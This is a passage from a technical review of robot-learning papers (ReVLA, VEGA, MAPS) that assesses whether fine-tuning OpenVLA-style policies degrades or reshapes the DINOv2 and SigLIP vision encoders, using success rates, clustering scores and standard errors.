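Restoring DINOv2 raised success by 8 points when done at once and 12 points when done gradually, compared with the policy trained further on Fractal. The standard error of each difference is slightly under four points. Restoring SigLIP as well added 7 points when done at once and 2 points when done gradually, with standard errors of about four points, so its benefit is uncertain.

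SigLIP's effect was measured only after DINOv2 had been restored to its original weights. When two restorations fix some of the same problems, the second usually appears less useful, so this result doesn't show that DINOv2 is the more important encoder to restore. Restoring SigLIP alone might also have produced a gain of 8 to 12 points.

The robot often grasped an object but failed to lift it. Grasping succeeded in 34.8% of attempts with OpenVLA, 49.5% after restoring both encoders at once and 57.9% after restoring them gradually. The *ReVLA* abstract reports gains of 77% for grasping and 66% for lifting. These are relative increases, and the abstract swaps them, since the results show 66% for grasping and 77% for lifting.

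Restoring the encoders didn't make the policy worse at a familiar task. In simulated scenes that closely matched the Fractal data, the policy trained further on Fractal picked up a Coke can in 36.1% of attempts, and the version with both encoders restored gradually did so in 60.0%. Dey and colleagues also compared ReVLA with OpenVLA on a real WidowX arm, with ten attempts per task. With an unfamiliar toy lobster, ReVLA succeeded four times and OpenVLA never did. ReVLA put a cup on a blue plate five times and OpenVLA did so twice. On a familiar task with a banana, ReVLA succeeded eight times and OpenVLA nine. The totals of 17 and 11 out of 30 are too close to establish a difference.

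### Why restoring weights doesn't measure reliance

Like other forms of retraining, ReVLA changes more than the encoders. It also trains the projector and Llama 2 for another 100,000 steps, so they could learn to use DINOv2 more or less than before.

Suppose OpenVLA's DINOv2 had learned to respond strongly to the laboratory backgrounds in its robot data, and this misled the policy in new scenes. Restoring the original weights could raise success either because the policy begins to use DINOv2's better features or because it learns to ignore DINOv2 and is no longer misled. Reliance on DINOv2 would rise in the first case and fall in the second.

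Putting the original DINOv2 into a finished OpenVLA without further training wouldn't solve the problem, because the projector would then receive unfamiliar features.

Another weakness of the comparison with the Fractal baseline is that the baseline continued to update both encoders on Fractal, while the ReVLA versions did not. Some of the gain could therefore come from not training the encoders on a narrow dataset, whatever weights they had. A useful control would freeze both encoders at their OpenVLA weights and train everything else on Fractal, but Dey and colleagues don't report one.

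### Robot training and the grouping of patches

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VEGA*, reached a more favourable view of what robot training does to DINOv2. They compared the original encoder and OpenVLA's copy with FiT3D, a DINOv2 trained further on indoor scenes. FiT3D's developers built a 3D model of each scene from photographs at several angles, attached DINOv2 features to points in the model and rendered those features from each camera position. They then trained DINOv2 to reproduce the rendered features, so that its features for an object would stay consistent as the viewpoint changed.

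Wang and colleagues used k-means clustering to divide each image's patches into groups with similar features. To compare two encoders' groupings, they used the adjusted Rand index:

ARI = (A − E) / (M − E).

A is the number of pairs of patches that both encoders put in the same group. E is the number expected by chance given the group sizes, and M is the average number of same-group pairs in the two groupings. The score is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

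The features from OpenVLA's DINOv2 and FiT3D were more similar to each other than either set was to the original DINOv2's. When plotted as colours, the fine-tuned features also looked more like FiT3D's, with more coherent regions. Wang and colleagues suggest that robot training partly moves DINOv2 towards a more spatially organized representation.

The comparison covers only a few robot scenes, and other changes could produce the same result. Any training that smooths out small differences between neighbouring patches could make two encoders' groupings more alike, even if neither had learned more about three-dimensional space. Some of the difference attributed to robot training could also have existed before that training. OpenVLA's configuration file specifies a version of DINOv2 with "registers", extra tokens that give cleaner feature maps, and *VEGA* doesn't specify whether its original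 DINOv2 had them.

### Can both findings be right?

ReVLA's depth test and VEGA's clustering test measure different things, so both findings could be correct. Suppose each patch has two features. One is 10 on a mug and 0 on the table, and the other rises from 0 to 1 with distance from the camera. Clustering the patches into two groups separates the mug from the table because the first feature varies much more. If training erases the second feature, the groups stay the same and the ARI is 1, but a readout can no longer distinguish the near edge of the table from the far edge.

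DINOv2 could therefore have become better at separating objects and worse at representing depth, or it could have kept the depth information in a new form that ReVLA's readouts couldn't use. The effect could also depend on the images. Wang and colleagues used robot scenes, and if Dey and colleagues used ordinary rooms, the encoder might have lost depth information for rooms while keeping it for tabletops.

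The evidence doesn't show which of these explanations is correct, but it makes it hard to justify the strongest reading of ReVLA, that robot training destroyed DINOv2's spatial understanding in general. The clustering result doesn't prove that depth information survived, either. It would be much more informative to train new readouts, ideally on the layer that feeds the policy, and report their errors on both kinds of image.

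### Training DINOv2 to match 3D features

Wang and colleagues' training method, VEGA, starts with OpenVLA-OFT and encourages its DINOv2 features to match those of a frozen FiT3D. A small network φ first transforms the DINOv2 vector dᵢ for each patch, and the extra loss is the average cosine distance between the result and FiT3D's vector fᵢ:

L_align = average over i of [1 − cos(φ(dᵢ), fᵢ)].

The full training loss is the ordinary action loss plus 0.1 × L_align. After training, Wang and colleagues discard φ and FiT3D, so the policy runs at its usual speed. They align only DINOv2, and *VEGA* reports no version that aligns SigLIP instead.

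The method was tested on six simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, with 100 attempts per task. The easy setting resembled the demonstrations, and the hard one varied the clutter, lighting, textures and table height.

| Method | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.0% | 22.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT with Spatial Forcing | 64.2% | 27.8% |
| VEGA | 67.5% | 30.7% |

Most of the improvement in the easy setting came from two tasks, Beat Block, where success rose from 2% to 38%, and Turn Switch, where it rose from 20% to 39%. The average gains over OpenVLA-OFT are too large to attribute to chance variation between attempts, but they could still reflect variation between training runs. When the weight of the extra loss was 0.05 instead of 0.1, success in the hard setting fell to 21.7%, slightly below that of the policy with no alignment.

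Spatial Forcing, an earlier method, aligns visual tokens inside the language model with features from a 3D model. The DINOv2 and SigLIP features are already merged at that point, yet the method achieved about two-thirds of VEGA's gain in both settings. VEGA's advantage of about three points is less than two standard errors. These results suggest that 3D training can help a policy, but not that DINOv2 is the only or best encoder to apply it to.

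### Four versions of pretraining

A separate experiment in *VEGA* gives better evidence that DINOv2's features can affect the finished policy. Wang and colleagues trained four versions of OpenVLA on BridgeData V2, starting DINOv2 from either its original weights or FiT3D's. For each starting point, they trained one version with the encoder frozen and one with it trainable. They then fine-tuned all four on simulated tasks.

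| DINOv2's starting weights | During Bridge training | Move card, easy / hard | Second task, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Frozen | 4% / 8% | 18% / 12% |
| Original | Trainable | 14% / 8% | 25% / 10% |
| FiT3D | Frozen | 62% / 13% | 35% / 22% |
| FiT3D | Trainable | 57% / 16% | 25% / 4% |

*VEGA* labels the second task Click Bell, probably by mistake. The standard OpenVLA-OFT scores 20% and 8% in that column, which are its Turn Switch results elsewhere in the paper. Its main Click Bell results are 95% and 46%.

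On the easy card task, starting from FiT3D raised success by 58 points with a frozen encoder and 43 with a trainable one. The original DINOv2 and SigLIP together therefore lacked something that training could use. If the gain is repeatable, DINOv2's stream must have affected the policy, at least during training.

The improvement was much smaller in the hard setting, and on the second task it disappeared when the encoder was trainable. Wang and colleagues report that the original and FiT3D versions had almost identical loss and action accuracy throughout Bridge training, and they take this as evidence that the later gains came entirely from better spatial features. But each version had only one training run, so a poor fine-tuning run for the original DINOv2 could explain part of the 43-point gap.

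### Freezing or restraining each encoder

*MAPS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains the only direct comparison in which either DINOv2 or SigLIP could stay frozen while the other learned. The paper starts from pretrained vision-language models and trains two small policies, each using both encoders. It tests MiniVLA-OFT in the SimplerEnv simulator and VLA-Adapter on LIBERO.

| Frozen during robot training | SimplerEnv, familiar | SimplerEnv, unfamiliar | LIBERO, familiar | LIBERO, unfamiliar |
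|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither encoder | 13.5% | 8.9% | 83% | 2.5% |
| DINOv2 | 30.5% | 31.8% | 89% | 3.0% |
| SigLIP | 31.0% | 29.1% | 73% | 1.0% |
| Both | 20.0% | 14.7% | 92% | 2.3% |

The SimplerEnv figures for unfamiliar conditions are averages of the three categories that Huang and colleagues report. Their own averages differ slightly, at 33.6% with DINOv2 frozen and 29.7% with SigLIP frozen.

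They conclude that preserving DINOv2 matters more and put its advantage in unfamiliar conditions at roughly five points. Their tables show a smaller difference, about three or four points on SimplerEnv and two on LIBERO, where every version almost always failed. The SimplerEnv scores appear to come from 50 attempts per familiar task and 150 per unfamiliar category. If so, the standard error of the difference in unfamiliar conditions is about three points.

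The familiar LIBERO tasks show a larger gap, with 89% success when DINOv2 was frozen and 73% when SigLIP was frozen. However, the results don't support a fixed ranking of the encoders, because the effect of freezing one depended on whether the other was also frozen. Freezing SigLIP lowered LIBERO success by 10 points when DINOv2 was trainable but raised it by 3 when DINOv2 was frozen. On SimplerEnv, freezing SigLIP raised success by 17.5 points when DINOv2 was trainable and lowered it by 10.5 when DINOv2 was frozen.

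Huang and colleagues' own method, also called MAPS, restrains the encoders without freezing them. Let θ₀ be a module's pretrained weights and θ̃ its weights after an ordinary training step. The method pulls them back towards θ₀:

θ = θ̃ − λr(θ̃ − θ₀).

Here r is the fraction of the new distance from θ₀ that this step added, or zero if the distance didn't grow. The correction applies only when the gradient indicates that moving towards θ₀ would also reduce the training loss. If a step increases the distance from 3 to 4, then λ = 1 brings it back to 3 and λ = ⅔ reduces it to 3.33.

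DINOv2 gets the largest λ and SigLIP the next largest. In the four-module version of the algorithm, SigLIP gets two-thirds of DINOv2's value, the connection to the language model gets one-third, and the language model gets zero. After training, DINOv2 had moved least from its pretrained weights, followed by SigLIP. The method imposed this order, so it doesn't show which encoder needed to change more.

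MAPS raised MiniVLA-OFT's success on SimplerEnv from 13.5% to 30.0% in familiar conditions and from 8.9% to 35.8% in unfamiliar ones. Freezing DINOv2 worked almost as well. For the larger OpenVLA-OFT, success stayed at 23.0% in familiar conditions and rose from 8.7% to 17.1% in unfamiliar ones. On LIBERO, its scores hardly changed, falling from 92% to 90% on familiar tasks and rising from 5.0% to 5.5% on unfamiliar ones.

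With one λ applied to every module, MiniVLA-OFT scored only 13.6% in unfamiliar conditions on SimplerEnv, so varying the restraint seems to help. But MAPS also leaves the language model unrestrained, which may account for most of the difference. Huang and colleagues don't report a version that restrains SigLIP more than DINOv2, so we can't tell whether treating the two encoders differently helped.

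### Does DINOv2 supply geometry and SigLIP meaning?

VEGA's pretraining experiment provides the best support for DINOv2 having a spatial role, since changing only DINOv2's starting weights had a large effect on how well the policy moved a card. FiT3D's training was designed to improve spatial consistency, but it may also have improved the features in other ways, such as making objects easier to separate, so the gain can't be attributed to geometry alone.

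One observation in *MAPS* suggests otherwise. With both encoders frozen, a policy could grasp a bowl but failed to place it accurately on a plate, which Huang and colleagues attribute to poor depth reasoning. If the original DINOv2 supplied all the geometry a robot needs, preserving it should have helped. But this is a single qualitative example, and the encoders may have supplied good features that the policy didn't learn to use.

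There is some evidence that SigLIP supplies meaning in the categories behind MAPS's SimplerEnv averages.

| Frozen during robot training | Familiar tasks in new scenes | New objects of familiar kinds | New kinds of object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither encoder | 12.7% | 2.0% | 12.0% |
| DINOv2 | 32.7% | 51.3% | 11.3% |
| SigLIP | 29.3% | 35.3% | 22.7% |
| Both | 20.0% | 13.3% | 10.7% |

The policy with only SigLIP frozen succeeded twice as often with new kinds of object as the policy with only DINOv2 frozen. This would make sense if the original SigLIP helps a robot recognize things missing from its training data. But the policy with both encoders frozen also kept the original SigLIP, and it succeeded only 10.7% of the time. Either the original SigLIP helps only when DINOv2 can adapt, or the difference comes from variation between training runs.

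ReVLA's results fit the claim less well. If SigLIP's main job is to identify objects, restoring it should help most when the robot has to choose the right object among distractors. But under the immediate schedule, adding SigLIP to the restored encoders raised success by 11 points with the object alone and by only 4 with distractors. Under the gradual schedule, the gains were 3 and 0 points. The effect also differed by object. Across both schedules, with distractors present, restoring SigLIP raised the number of successes in 72 attempts from 14 to 29 for the pear but lowered it from 31 to 13 for the tomato can. A general improvement in recognizing objects wouldn't explain that drop.

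Several design choices assume the claim, so they are not evidence for it. VEGA aligns DINOv2 because Wang and colleagues already regard it as the spatial encoder. MAPS restrains DINOv2 the most, partly because Huang and colleagues credit it with geometric knowledge, and Dey and colleagues restore SigLIP because they expect it to help describe unfamiliar objects. These methods work, but the opposite choices might have worked as well. OpenVLA compared policies with and without DINOv2 and found no clear pattern across tasks.

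The evidence about SigLIP is especially thin. Kachaev and colleagues found the loss of symbol knowledge in the whole model, not specifically in SigLIP. No published study seems to have trained new readouts for depth and object identity on OpenVLA's SigLIP before and after robot training. Such a study could use stored images and the released weights. After fine-tuning, SigLIP might represent depth as well as DINOv2 does, in which case DINOv2 wouldn't be the policy's only source of geometry.

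A matching robot experiment would restore only SigLIP and compare the result with restoring only DINOv2. INSAIT has publicly released *ReVLA-Bridge*, a version of ReVLA fine-tuned on Bridge, so other researchers can compare a SigLIP-only version with it.
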